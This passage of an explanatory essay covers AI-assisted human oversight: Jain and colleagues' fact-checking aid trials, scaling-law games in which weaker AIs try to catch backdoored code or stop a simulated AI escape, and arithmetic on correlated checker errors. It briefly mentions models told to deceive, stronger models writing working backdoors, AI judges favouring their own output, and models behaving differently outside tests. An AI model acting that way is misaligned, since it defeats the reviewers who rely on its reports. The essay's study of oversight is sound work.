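Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. The most useful was showing them the search results and quotations but hiding the checker's reasoning and verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, this raised individual accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When it was wrong, the evidence did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0 percent with it and 61.5 percent without it. With majority votes from people who saw this evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

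When people also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose further if the checker was right, but they did worse than with no help if it was wrong. This effect may also explain why the physicians who used CORA gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, since CORA had shown them its answer next to the sources.

A one-round debate, in which the checker argued for both verdicts, neither helped nor hurt. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored it. The format was much simpler than in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and people could search the web themselves, so this is only modest evidence against debate.

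In a later round, participants from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7 percent. The quoted evidence no longer improved their work on the uncertain sentences, and showing the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made it worse. The form of help that works best for new reviewers could therefore be harming their work a few months later.

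Most of the remaining errors were in sentences that no person had checked. The reported figures imply that the checker was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it handled alone, while people got about 43 of their 280 wrong. Anyone who signed off on the whole set would mainly be relying on the checker's confidence level to show which sentences needed human review.

### How the capability gap affects oversight

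People don't improve with each new model release, so review methods that work now may fail as AI gets better. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using games in which a weaker AI tries to catch or resist a stronger one. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A player rated 400 points higher is expected to win an ordinary contest about 91 percent of the time.

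| Game | What the weaker AI has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who the hidden killer is | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time, and debate's estimated success rate at this gap is barely higher than that.

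The estimates already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each had a 90 percent chance of success, a chain of five would succeed only 59 percent of the time.

The figures are extrapolated from games between AI models that researchers had told to deceive, so they don't predict how often a human reviewer would fail. The differences between games are more informative. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the defender, though the stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, not at hiding them. A company designing a review would do well to choose a format in which greater ability helps the reviewer more than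 the deceiver.

### The dispute over relying on a second machine

In most of these methods, the person who signs relies on one AI to help judge another. Supporters can compare this person to a doctor who prescribes a drug after a blood test. The doctor hasn't inspected the machine that analyzed the blood, but knows how often it is wrong and what can interfere with it. On this view, an AI-assisted signature is meaningful if someone has measured how many errors the person and the AI catch together and knows the conditions under which that figure holds. *READY or Not* similarly proposes reporting the reliability, cost and oversight burden of a particular combination of people and AI, instead of certifying the AI alone.

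Critics reply that this only moves the reviewer's trust to another machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that AI agents that monitor other agents face the same risks as the ones they monitor. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), an AI judge may also have hidden biases, or a more powerful model may exploit it. The comparison with a blood test is weakest here, because two language models may have learned the same mistake from the same texts, whereas a blood analyzer's errors don't share a cause with the patient's illness.

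An AI judge may also favor work like its own. Language models that grade text tend to score their own output higher than other text that people consider equally good, which is a good reason not to let a model check its own work.

The damage from shared errors is easy to calculate. If each of two checkers misses a share *m* of the errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

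*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

Suppose an AI produces 50 wrong outputs and each checker catches 80 percent of errors.

| Correlation between the checkers' misses | First checker misses | Second checker catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 (identical) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A weaker checker with different knowledge can be more useful than a second strong one. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are slips, such as a wrong unit, and 20 come from an outdated rule that AI models tend to believe. An AI checker that catches 90 percent of the slips but only 10 percent of the rule errors finds 29 errors and leaves 21. A second AI with the same strengths would find only four or five of those 21. A person who catches half of the errors of either kind would find ten or eleven, even though they would catch only 25 of the original 50 if they worked alone, fewer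 than the AI's 29.

The example assumes that the person judges the output independently. If they see that the AI checker found nothing wrong and stop looking, the advantage disappears. The example also shows how a test can mislead, because an organization that planted only slips would measure a catch rate of 90 percent when the true rate was 58 percent.

The critics' objection doesn't apply equally to every machine. A program that checks formal proofs doesn't share a language model's misunderstandings, although people still have to confirm that the proved theorem is the one they wanted. Combining people and AI can also help when they find different things difficult, as it did with the uncertain sentences in Jain and colleagues' trial.

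A catch rate measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another. Researchers can measure it only where someone knows the answers, while the methods are meant for work where nobody does. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Either the AI under review or the AI checking it might therefore behave differently in real use.

The supporters are right about work that is expensive but possible to check. A company can pay experts to examine a sample thoroughly, or wait for the results, and learn what its reviewers missed. For work beyond every expert, the company has to extrapolate the catch rate from easier tasks. A reviewer who signs off can then report that a method found no fault, but nobody yet knows how much assurance that gives.

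### What the signer would have to know

Unlike scalable oversight, Colorado's rules bar AI from assisting the review that a rejected applicant can request. The ban makes sense for a tenant's file, which a person can read and judge. If the same ban applied to output that nobody can judge unaided, the only options would be to rubber-stamp it or to have no sign-off.

A rule could instead depend on what kind of help the AI gives. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that having the AI find and quote documents is safer than having it supply a verdict, at least for inexperienced reviewers. Some risk remains, because the AI chooses which documents the reviewer sees. Gaube and colleagues' definition of human oversight allows technological support but requires the oversight itself to be a deliberate human activity.

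A reviewer who relies on AI help needs to know how the method works, where it has been tested and when it fails. Suppose one AI has changed 40 files of a hospital's scheduling software, another has criticized the change, and a manager must decide whether to approve it.

To understand the method, the manager should find out whether the critic is the same model as the author and whether it read all 40 files together or one at a time. The manager also needs to know what work the critic leaves to them, such as deciding which of the problems it reports are real.

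The critic may have been tested on a much narrower range of code than it has to review. If its catch rate comes from short programs with planted bugs, that rate is weak evidence of how well it will catch a fault caused by how six files interact. The test should also have included sound code, to measure false alarms. *LLM Wardens* (2026), which studies a second AI that helps people deal with a persuasive one, similarly includes conversations in which the first AI has no hidden goal.

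This kind of review can fail in some predictable ways. If the hospital's instructions are ambiguous, the author and critic models may misread them in the same way. A new version of either model makes the old test results less reliable. If the critic's list of complaints is long, the manager may tire and dismiss valid ones.

The manager should also know what their own review adds. Suppose a test uses 100 faulty changes, and the critic finds the fault in 80. If the manager accepts all 80 warnings and finds one of the other 20 faults, the total is 81. If the manager finds that extra fault but dismisses five correct warnings as false alarms, the total is 76, fewer than the hospital would have caught by acting on every warning. The manager's review might still be worthwhile if it keeps sound changes from being rejected because of false alarms. To catch more faults, the manager would do better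 to spend the time asking the hospital's schedulers what the software is supposed to do, since the critic has only the written instructions.
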